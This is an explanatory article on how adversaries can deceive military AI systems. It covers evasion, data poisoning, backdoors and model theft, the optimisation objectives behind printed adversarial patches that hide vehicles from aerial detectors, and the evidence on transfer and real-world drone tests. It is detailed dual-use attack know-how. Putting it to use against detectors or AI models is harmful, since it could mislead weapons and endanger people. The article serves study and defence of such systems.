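# How autonomous military systems can be deceived or breached: adversarial attacks, air gaps and the evidence from tests and war

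## What is a closed-loop military AI system, and where can an adversary reach it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and track objects in sensor data, steer vehicles and advise commanders. Most of this software relies on machine learning, in which a model learns statistical patterns from many examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs of trucks and tanks, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The method works well on inputs that resemble the examples, but an opponent who controls the model's inputs or the examples it learns from can push it towards particular errors. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. In military settings, it overlaps with the older fields of electronic warfare (the contest over radio and radar signals) and the protection of computer networks that armed forces keep apart from the internet.

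### The loop

A small drone might be tasked with finding and following a vehicle. Its camera records a picture, and a model called a detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.91". The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Once an object is chosen from those that remain, a second model, called a tracker, follows it from frame to frame. A decision stage then determines whether to keep following, alert an operator, break off or, if the drone carries a warhead, attack. The flight controller measures how far the vehicle is from the centre of the picture and turns the drone to reduce that distance. Because the drone has moved, the next picture shows the vehicle from a new position, and the sequence repeats many times a second.

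Control engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it senses next, and the system uses those readings to choose its next action without waiting for a person. An unguided artillery shell has no such loop, since nothing that happens at the target can change its path after firing. Feedback lets the drone adjust when the wind gusts or a driver turns off the road. But a wrong reading can also move the aircraft, which changes the next picture it takes.

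"Closed" has another meaning in military computing. A closed network is one that outsiders cannot join, and the strictest version is an air gap, which physically separates a computer or network from the internet and other less trusted networks. A system can have a closed loop without a closed network, or the reverse. A thermostat with a web connection runs a closed loop on an open network, while a classified archive may sit behind an air gap and control nothing. A drone that flies with no data link has both a closed loop and a closed network.

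An air gap blocks network connections, but not what a system takes in through its sensors. A drone with its transmitters off still sees the ground through its camera. If it navigates by satellite, it depends on radio signals that an enemy can drown in noise (jamming) or replace with false ones that the receiver accepts (spoofing). Some weapons depend on the enemy's own transmissions. The Israeli Harpy drone, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates to the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar emitters, so the radar's crew controls the signal that guides it.

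The philosopher David Danks argued in IEEE Spectrum that militaries cannot count on carefully constructed deceptions being rare. A civilian operator might hope to meet few of them in everyday life, because each one takes effort to build. But militaries want machines for enemy-held and contested ground because it is the most dangerous for soldiers, and it is dangerous largely because the enemy has the most control over it.

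### Where people stand in the loop

A person can approve each action before the machine takes it ("human in the loop"), watch the machine act and hold a veto ("human on the loop"), or have no part after launch ("human out of the loop"). American policy uses similar but not identical categories. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can halt an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. These definitions follow the 2023 text, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update within 90 days.

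The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the semi-autonomous category to "human in the loop". That is fair as shorthand, but the human choice can come early in the loop. Under the directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it homes in by itself on a target that a person picked. The category also includes munitions that lock on after launch, where the operator relies on tactics to make it likely that only the intended targets are in view when the seeker switches on. In both cases the machine runs the last part of the loop alone, so a manipulation that takes effect after the human choice may meet no further human check. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive's demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment" as covering broader decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, not as requiring hands-on control.

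The same machine can also change category. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which its chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and crashes into its target) may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission changes. So assessing how exposed a type of drone is to deception requires knowing which mode it is flying in.

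### How much of the loop runs alone today

Military systems are less autonomous than their marketing suggests, though more autonomous than they were a few years ago. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine there. People still do much of the work. A strike by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, typically takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage.

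Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, combined human target selection with drones that could sense, track and move without a pilot. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the quadcopters could then correct their flight paths after losing the radio link, pick out and rank targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact.

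Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that entered use in February 2025, is the closest known case to a fully automated loop, but accounts of it conflict. Just Security cites reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts off radio control. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but the same article calls the V2U "fully autonomous". The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. CSIS's definition requires a machine to take a goal and work out its own route, navigation, target and method of attack, and a drone could fall short of that and still finish a strike alone. Neither source gives figures on how often the V2U finishes a strike without an operator.

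Automation has also spread to the software that supports weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which it uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal program of record. Maven is a decision-support system, which means it analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using a large general-purpose model from a company such as Anthropic inside an autonomous weapon.

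### Four points of entry

The Department of Defense directive lists what can make a weapon fail. Many of the causes are enemy actions: jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. The list also includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. These causes fall into four groups, based on where the adversary gets in.

The scene and its signals are the easiest parts for an adversary to reach. An adversary can paint a vehicle, put out a decoy or transmit a false signal without access to the drone's computer. The machine may work as designed and still reach the wrong answer because the input was false.

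An adversary can also tamper with the training data and the model long before a battle. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge in December 2025, lists the places where armed forces store and label data as targets, alongside sensors and communication links. In her naval example, a sonar classifier trained on corrupted data confuses friendly ships with hostile ones. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, many military systems depend on models and tools from civilian research, so part of the supply chain lies outside any military perimeter.

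Networks and storage media are the third group. Even an isolated system needs maps, mission plans, software updates and new model files, and somebody has to carry them across the air gap. Intruders have used this route against military networks.

An adversary can also reach the people who rely on the system's output. Danks worried less about direct attacks on a weapon's decision-making than about the slow corruption of what commanders believe. Surveillance now produces far more data than analysts can look at, so software sorts it first. Some sensors process images on board and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image, the one thing that might expose a deception, may no longer exist when someone wants to check it.

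### The standard names for the attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a common vocabulary for this field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker controls, knows and wants. It treats break-ins at the surrounding computers as ordinary cybersecurity, so it covers an intrusion into an air-gapped network only once the intruder uses it to alter data or a model.

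An evasion attack changes the input of a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. In its classic form the attacker looks for the smallest change that works. If *x* is the original image, *f* the model, *t* the label that the attacker wants and *δ* the change, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

where the double bars measure the overall size of the change. Keeping *δ* small keeps it invisible to a human. On a battlefield that matters less than surviving distance, angle and weather, and an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in the scene, gives up invisibility altogether.

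Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or, in systems that consult stored documents as they work, the data it later looks up. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks that alter the model's parameters directly. Some poisoning degrades a model's performance overall, which testing has a fair chance of catching. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and it is harder to find because the model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. The attacker usually has to tamper with the training data beforehand and later also put the trigger in front of the sensor. An attacker who can alter the training code can plant a backdoor that way instead.

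In model theft, which the taxonomy calls "model extraction", an attacker learns about a model's structure or parameters, often by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. An enemy may also recover the model from a drone that crashes on its side of the front. The theft does no immediate harm to the system, but the attacker can use what it learns in a later attack.

### What the attacker knows and wants

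A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attack is made without access to the model's internals. Grey-box attacks fall in between, and the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters. Researchers often assume white-box access because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it tests a system against the worst case. A high success rate in a white-box experiment is therefore weak evidence of what an enemy with ordinary intelligence about the system would manage.

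Black-box attacks, which the taxonomy calls the most practical kind, are practical against a commercial service because anyone can submit images to it, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker cannot query an enemy drone this way, so they would usually have to build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the drone's model, which researchers call transfer. Transfer does happen, partly because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Militaries often build on civilian models, which should help the attacker guess a good substitute.

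Real adversaries may use simpler methods than these. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 web page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation. Phishing filters are very different from weapons, but attackers have the same incentive to use the easiest method that works.

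The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's aim. Hiding a vehicle is easier than creating a false target, because the attack succeeds if the detector misses the vehicle, detects it with too little confidence, or labels it as something else, such as a shed. To create a false target, the attacker must produce one particular label, with enough confidence to pass the threshold and for long enough that the tracker keeps following it. In an early face-recognition experiment, Sharif and colleagues achieved both aims with printed spectacle frames that let the wearer either escape recognition or pass as somebody else. An attacker may also try only to slow the model down with inputs that take longer to process, which is a problem for a machine that has to steer several times a second.

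These aims serve different purposes in war. A missed target protects the defender's forces. A false target draws fire, wastes munitions or, at worst, directs a weapon at something its owner never meant to hit. Arif lists misdirected strikes and the killing of friendly troops among the possible results. An operator who must approve a strike may notice that a false target on the screen looks wrong, but has nothing to question when the detector misses a vehicle.

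## How does a printed pattern make a detector miss a vehicle?

A detector misses a vehicle when none of the boxes it proposes around that vehicle scores above the threshold. An attacker can therefore hide a truck by lowering those scores far enough. The detector computes each score from the pixels through a long chain of simple arithmetic, so an attacker with a copy of the model can work out how each pixel affects the score.

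### Scores and gradients

YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that researchers still use in experiments on aerial images, divides the picture into grids of several sizes to find both large and small objects. At each grid position it proposes boxes and gives each one an objectness score, an estimate of the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. It scores the type of object separately. It usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one truck, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

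Developers train a network by calculating how its error would change if they adjusted each internal parameter slightly, then moving all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed and run the same calculation on the pixels. The result, called the gradient, lists how steeply the objectness score rises or falls as each pixel value changes. If brightening a pixel raises the score, the attacker darkens it. After adjusting the pixels slightly, the attacker recalculates the gradient and adjusts them again.

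Each change can be tiny because there are so many of them. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and small changes add up when they all shift the classifier's output in the same direction. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a classifier labels "robin" with 98 percent confidence. When each pixel value is changed by at most 4 steps out of 255, the classifier gets the label wrong, though a person sees no difference.

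Szegedy and colleagues reported this weakness in 2013, and the early attacks spread faint noise over the whole image. That only works if the attacker can edit the image file. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an enemy is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor. In 2017 Brown and colleagues confined the change to a colourful sticker that could fool a classifier wherever it appeared in the image. In 2019 Thys and colleagues printed a patch that hid people from a detector, and most later work follows their approach.

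### The patch objective

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, apply that approach to cars seen from above. A computer pastes a patch *P* into many training images and adjusts its colours to make the following quantity as small as possible for each image *i*:

$$L_i(P)=\max(\hat S_i)+\lambda_{\text{print}}\,\text{NPS}(P)+\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\,\text{TV}(P)$$

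Here *Ŝᵢ* is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives when the patch is in the picture. The objective uses the highest of them because one confident box can still reveal the car, even if the average score is low. Each step lowers the score of whichever box is currently highest, and once another box overtakes it, the next step lowers that one instead.

The non-printability score (NPS) grows as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues, who made the spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, introduced it with a generic list of printable colours. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) instead measured a real printer's output by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46 percent less vivid on average than requested. Restricting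 the patch to the scanned colours strengthened the attack on three of six conventional segmentation models, which label every pixel rather than draw boxes, but weakened it on two of four detectors.

TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle that a printer or camera would blur. The weights λ set how much each penalty counts. When Woo and Lee removed the TV penalty, a patch around the car cut objectness by only 33 percent on average. The cut was about 80 percent at moderate weights, but only 47 percent at a very high weight, which made the patch a nearly uniform colour.

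Some of a patch's effect comes from covering part of the vehicle. Woo and Lee measured their detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well its boxes match the real objects. It was 56 percent on clean images, 20 percent with random patterns on the car roofs and 6 percent with optimised patches, so an arbitrary patch accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern. Their objectness figures support that better than their precision figures do, because the optimised patch cut objectness by 73 percent and the random one by 29 percent.

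Shrestha and colleagues found that the pattern itself had a much smaller effect. In simulated aerial images, their printable roof decals made four detectors miss between 3 and 7 percent of the vehicles they had found before. An ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1 to 5 percent, and the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a control of the same size.

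Shrestha and colleagues mapped which parts of an image supported the label "vehicle" in a segmentation model. The decal reduced support in the area it covered, and no more than 6 percent of the total support lay inside it, so it had not worked by distracting the model, which is how people often describe patches. The team could not get usable maps for detectors. A patch does not have to touch the vehicle. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips placed around the car reduced objectness by 86 percent, more than the roof patch did, probably because the detector also relies on context such as road texture and shadows.

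### Averaging over angles, distances and light

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, when the drone has turned or a cloud has covered the sun. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by optimising for a whole range of views at once, and demonstrated it with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. The method, expectation over transformation, looks for the patch with the lowest average score:

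$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L\big(x,\,t(P)\big)\right]$$

where *x* is a training image, *t* is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness, and 𝔼 stands for the average over both. The computer cannot try every combination, so it draws new ones at each step and relies on thousands of steps to approximate the average. Shrestha and colleagues also vary the ink and the reflectance of the printed surface.

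A patch designed to work in many conditions is less effective than one fitted to a single image. When Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate patch for each of 24 images, the segmentation model missed the vehicle every time. A single patch meant for every vehicle, altitude and position succeeded on 58 percent of the same images, and on 42 percent once they restricted it to printable designs. The individually fitted patches also made the model miss much of the vehicle outside the area they covered, whereas the general ones had little effect there. Pictures in which a small sticker hides a whole vehicle from a model may therefore show patches fitted to that one image, which an enemy on the ground could not prepare in advance.

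It is less clear whether adding more kinds of variation helps. Woo and Lee included simulated rain, fog and snow during optimisation and concluded that this did not improve the attack, because a roof patch trained this way reduced objectness by 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for one trained without weather. But the weather-trained patches reduced average precision slightly more in all three placements they tried, and average precision is closer to what a user of the detector cares about. The experiment therefore does not settle whether simulating weather strengthens the attack.

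### Why fine detail never reaches the camera

Altitude imposes a limit that no optimisation can remove. Shrestha and colleagues express it as the number of texels (the patch's own pixels) that fall across one pixel of the camera image:

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}$$

*R* is the number of texels along one side of the patch, *s* is that side's length in metres, and *g* is the width of ground covered by one image pixel, also in metres. In their example, a patch 2.0 metres wide has 256 texels along each side, so each texel is just under 8 millimetres wide. One image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The result is 256 × 0.056 / 2.0, or about 7.2.

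Each image pixel therefore blends a block of roughly 7 by 7 texels into one colour, and the patch appears as a square about 36 pixels wide. A camera needs at least two pixels to register a light stripe next to a dark one, so any pair narrower than about 11 centimetres disappears. If the drone doubles its height with the same lens, *g* doubles and the patch spans half as many pixels along each side. In simulations with the camera almost directly above the vehicle, the attack's success rate against a segmentation model fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres, though each figure is based on fewer than 70 views.

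An attacker can respond with coarser patterns. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, grouped the patch's pixels into blocks of uniform colour while optimising it. Their best patch cut a person detector's average precision to 16 percent in digital tests, while a conventional patch cut it to 25 percent. But a coarser pattern gives the optimiser fewer values to adjust. When Shrestha and colleagues imposed all their constraints on a smaller decal, including the resolution limit and a plausible printed design, the number of adjustable values fell from 196,608 to 378 and the success rate fell from 4.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

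### How much does the attacker need to know?

All these calculations need gradients from a model, and an enemy rarely has the real one. To test how much that matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time, then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about it. Where the attacker lacked the model's parameters, the team trained a substitute and used its gradients.

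| What the attacker knows | Classifier accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

An attacker could do most of the damage without inside knowledge of the classifier. When the team blurred the black-box attacker's training images to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent. The white-box attack left the classifier less accurate than random guessing among the ten categories, which would give 10 percent.

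This was a toy problem, and several of its features favoured the attacker. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public set of 32-by-32-pixel images, each showing one object from ten equally common categories. The classifier had three layers and only had to name the object, not find it in a larger scene. The attacker could alter every pixel, which no printed patch can do. The RAND team also suspected that the images were so alike that an attacker's substitute model would closely resemble the target whatever data it was trained on. Military imagery varies far more, and an enemy may have few examples of it. The table's ranking is plausible for other systems, but the small gap between 8 and 18 percent may not hold. The team advised the Pentagon to run similar studies on the models it uses.

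### Transfer from one detector to another

A patch computed on one detector can be much less effective on a larger one. Bagley and colleagues computed patches on YOLOv2 and tested them on other person detectors. Their best patch cut average precision to 16 percent on YOLOv2, 34 percent on the smallest version of YOLOv5 and 78 percent on the largest. A patch of random noise cut it to 88 percent on the largest version, so the optimised pattern lowered it by only ten more points. They also tested the patches through a real camera on detectors not used to compute them, and found the transfer too weak to report.

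Similarity between models seems to explain part of the variation in how well patches transfer. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against roadside pedestrian detectors, reports that a patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87 percent of the time on YOLOv2. Patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 4 to 30 percent of the time on Faster R-CNN, which first picks out promising regions and then classifies them. Transfer also depended on direction. Patches made on a detector built on the transformer, a different type of network, fooled YOLO models about 74 percent of the time, while patches made on YOLO models fooled the transformer detector 16 to 62 percent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the target uses therefore has a better chance with a carefully chosen substitute.

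Other results are more favourable to the attacker. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports attacks that transferred successfully in both directions between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, though they were generally weaker on the more varied of its two image collections. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricted its patterns to a few camouflage colours and still lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37 across several YOLO models. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), patches for driving scenes also worked on three newer detectors. All three methods were designed to transfer, which may be why they did better.

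Patches that were not made for detectors have much less effect. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that such patches lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision only from 36.9 to 33.6. Adding image noise lowered it to 20.9, but the comparison has no figure for noise alone, so the patches may have contributed little to that drop.

Old patterns may also stop working. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested eleven current detectors on photographs of people in patterned shirts that earlier researchers had optimised against older detectors. The shirts had no effect on any of the eleven, which all found at least 95 percent of the wearers. That could matter to an army that paints such patterns on its vehicles, because its opponent can replace a detector with a software update.

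### Are newer models still vulnerable?

Newly computed patches still defeat many current detectors. Some newer detectors no longer produce an objectness score, but an attacker can optimise the patch against another score instead. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10 by minimising its confidence that a box contained a person.

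Liang and colleagues did the same across their eleven models, with a separate white-box patch for each. Five were vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and answer in text, here with the coordinates of a box. The team chose versions small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer. The attack on these models lowers the probability of the piece of text that begins the box. The team counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, to exclude cases where covering part of the person was enough to hide them.

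The patches defeated YOLO11s, a small recent detector, in 78 percent of those images, and the newer YOLO26s in 65 percent. YOLO-World, which searches for whatever object the user names, failed in only 18 percent. Failure rates for the vision-language models ranged from 9 percent for MiniCPM-V 4.6 to 58 percent for InternVL3-2B. Replacing a detector with a vision-language model therefore does not by itself protect against the patches, and the failure rate depends more on the particular model than on its type.

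The models also failed in different ways. Conventional detectors mostly returned no box. Three of the vision-language models nearly always returned a box but put it in the wrong place, and these models give no confidence score that a drone's software could use to reject it. InternVL3-2B mostly returned no box on images like those used to make the patch, but mostly misplaced the box on street scenes filmed from a car.

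The low failure rates may overstate how robust the models are, because a weak attack can also produce a low rate. Shrestha and colleagues first measured a white-box success rate of 0.5 percent against one segmentation model, then found that their optimisation had failed to converge. Fixing it raised the rate to 5.9 percent, which is still low. The three vision-language models that almost always return a box also had the three lowest failure rates, possibly because an attack designed to stop a box from appearing is poorly suited to them.

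Large commercial models are harder to attack because outsiders cannot compute their gradients. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, developed patches on several open models instead, aiming for a particular false answer, such as that a driving scene contained a stop sign. Their patches succeeded on 40 percent of images with GPT-4o, 26 percent with GPT-4.1 and 14.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, while two earlier patch methods stayed below 2 percent on all three. But they fitted each patch to a single scene and pasted it into the image file, an advantage that a printed patch would not have. The developers have since released several newer generations of these models.

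## Do these patterns work against a camera in the air?

A patch usually loses some of the effect it had as an image file once it is printed, fixed to a vehicle and photographed from a distance. Researchers call this loss the digital-to-physical gap, and few have measured it from above. Two teams filmed full-size vehicles outdoors and two more photographed scale models, and their results conflict.

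### A Jeep in the desert

Zhang and colleagues at RAND hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres) as it drove around a property in the California desert. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes what is evidently the same test in more technical detail. The team computed its patches with full knowledge of the detectors, printed them on sheets up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, and either fixed them to the Jeep or laid them along its route. The detectors were three versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee.

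The team first pasted the patches into image files, where they cut average precision to nearly zero. The larger of two patches lowered the Humvee detector's average precision from 71 percent to 2 percent. The detector still found nearly as many Humvees as before, with recall, roughly the share of real objects that a detector finds, falling only from 77 to 73 percent. These patches make a detector report objects that are not there, which lowers precision even when it also finds the real object. The detector trained on aerial photographs of cars missed almost all the cars, with recall falling from 62 percent to 1 percent.

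The printed patches did much worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, they disturbed the detectors only when the drone was below roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because above that the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even at 100 feet, the example frames show the detectors splitting the Jeep into two objects, which does little to hide it. That may be why Hartnett and colleagues described the result more harshly, saying they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. Neither publication gives a success rate by height.

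To find the fault, the team photographed the printed patches up close with a phone. The detectors again reported false objects on them, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted into the desert footage worked too. The most likely cause is scale. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across, and the team printed it at a fortieth of that size. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its original size removed the effect. The usual remedy is to optimise a patch over many sizes, but the team did this for only one patch and saw no improvement.

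The test is therefore better evidence of how easily a patch fails when its maker gets the scale wrong than of what a careful enemy could do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would take a patch at least as big as a football field, which rules out hiding moving vehicles this way. Their conclusion is persuasive for a camera at 25,000 feet, but it leaves open whether a patch could work against a small drone at 150 feet.

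### Cars filmed from a balcony and a drone

The main contrary evidence comes from Adelaide. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches for three real cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. The other was three 3.2-metre strips laid on the ground around the car. The team had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3.

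They scored the attack in several ways, and two of their measures track how far the objectness score falls. In the digital tests the same image exists with and without the patch, so they could compare the two scores for each car and average the relative drop:

$$\text{average objectness reduction}=\text{mean of }\frac{s-\tilde s}{s}$$

where *s* is the score without the patch and *s̃* the score with it. Outdoors nobody can film the same instant twice. There they divided the average score over all frames with the patch by the average over all frames without it:

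$$\text{objectness score ratio}=\frac{\text{mean of }\tilde s}{\text{mean of }s}$$

A strong attack gives a high reduction or a low ratio. A ratio of 0.25 means the car kept a quarter of its usual score, a reduction of 75 percent. The table converts the field ratios to reductions.

| Site and patch | Random pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, digital | Optimised pattern, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
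| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66–80% |
| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 25–57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25–79% |

On the side street, the roof patch worked at least as well on film as in the digital tests in five of six conditions, and slightly worse in the sixth. The strips outperformed the roof patch digitally but did worse than it outdoors. Woo and Lee's digital tests also favoured the strips, which reduced objectness by an average of 85.51 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car and the road, so a slight change of viewpoint or careless placement disrupts them, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

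The field results that Woo and Lee give, including a ratio of 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patch, are the Adelaide figures. Their table credits the earlier paper, and the frame counts match exactly, so the two papers contain only one field experiment. This affects the tally because Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as one of two independent studies that agree with their own failure to detect transfer, but the data behind that citation come from a team that reported success.

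The range of 0.197 to 0.343 also covers only the side street. The three cars had ratios of 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 when seen from the drone, the only flying camera in this experiment. The car with the lowest ratio was the only one parked in the shade, and it had scored lower than the others even without a patch, so it is hard to say why it was easier to hide.

A patch can lower a car's score without hiding the car from the detector. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5, a ratio of 0.343 lowers the average score to about 0.31, and the detector misses the car in most frames. A ratio of 0.746 lowers it only to about 0.67, so the detector still reports the car. The team also compared how often the detector found each car with and without the patch at a range of thresholds, and again the effect differed from car to car.

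The Adelaide team optimised the side-street patch on 780 photographs of that street and the car-park patch on 500 photographs of that car park, taken from the heights at which it later filmed, whereas an enemy would have to guess the drone's height, lens and direction. The Adelaide sheets were slightly smaller than RAND's largest but worked from above the height at which RAND's stopped working, so size alone cannot explain the different results. Much of the difference is probably due to a better match between the patch and the camera, and to a different objective, since the Adelaide patches lowered the detector's score for the car itself while RAND's mostly created false detections.

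### Why a plain sheet is the right control

Du and colleagues did not film the cars with an ordinary sheet of paper on the roof, so in the car park, covering the roof with anything might have worked as well as the optimised patch. The patch cut objectness by 49 percent on one car and 25 percent on another in the field, while a random pattern cut it by 51 percent in their digital tests for the car park. The side-street roof results are less open to this explanation, because the reductions of 66 to 80 percent are far above the 29 percent that a random pattern achieved.

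The right comparison for a patched vehicle is the same vehicle with a plain or unoptimised sheet of the same size in the same place, because then only the pattern can explain any difference in the results. A comparison with a bare vehicle doesn't isolate the pattern, since a patch also covers part of the roof and adds a rectangle with sharp edges.

If a tarpaulin hides a truck as well as an optimised patch does, the defender's problem is ordinary camouflage. The enemy needs neither a computer nor knowledge of the detector, so keeping the model secret would not help.

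### What a null result can rule out

Shrestha and colleagues tested their decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A model at one fiftieth of full size, photographed from one fiftieth of the distance, takes up as many pixels as the real vehicle. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, and calculated the camera height each would represent at full scale. In 21 pairs, this height was within the range of their simulations. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

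Zero successes in 21 attempts does not mean a success rate of zero. The usual way to express what it does mean is to ask how high the true rate could be before such a run of failures became implausible. With a 5 percent cut-off for "implausible" and *n* attempts, the answer is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which for 21 attempts gives 0.133. If the decal really worked 13.3 percent of the time, 21 failures in a row would still happen about once in twenty tries. The simulations had predicted a rate of 0.121 for views from almost directly above. At that rate, the chance of 21 straight failures is about 7 percent, so the experiment could not tell a decal that worked as predicted from one that did not work at all. Shrestha and colleagues say so themselves, and estimate that settling the question would take around 100 pairs.

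The bound is probably also too tight. The formula treats the 21 pairs as separate trials, but they came from only seven poses, and pictures of the same pose are likely to succeed or fail together. If each pose counts as a single trial, the formula gives a bound of 0.35.

The session's one success came at the closest distance, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. The team left it out of the calculation because the equivalent height was below the simulated range. The result fits the pattern in RAND's test and the simulations, where patches worked best at short range, but one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate.

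A test with a model on a driveway also leaves out the haze, vibration and weathered paint of real conditions, and the team warns against citing the bound as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors. Even a perfect experiment would leave a larger problem, which is that a defender wants to know that no patch will work, and each test tries only one or a few. The decal was weak against detectors even in simulation, so its failure when printed is weak evidence about stronger designs.

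The other test with models suggests the opposite. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patches that the team printed, photographed and then inserted into public aerial images. The detector missed some of the aircraft in those images altogether. The team also photographed patches on model aircraft, and reports strong effects on most of them at various angles and distances. This is decent evidence that a pattern can still work after being printed and photographed. It is weaker evidence about the effect of altitude, because the team didn't photograph the patches from the air.

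### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues make another argument for the defender. Even if a patch fools the detector in 99 percent of frames, a video camera recording 30 frames a second still gives the detector one successful frame every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle accurately.

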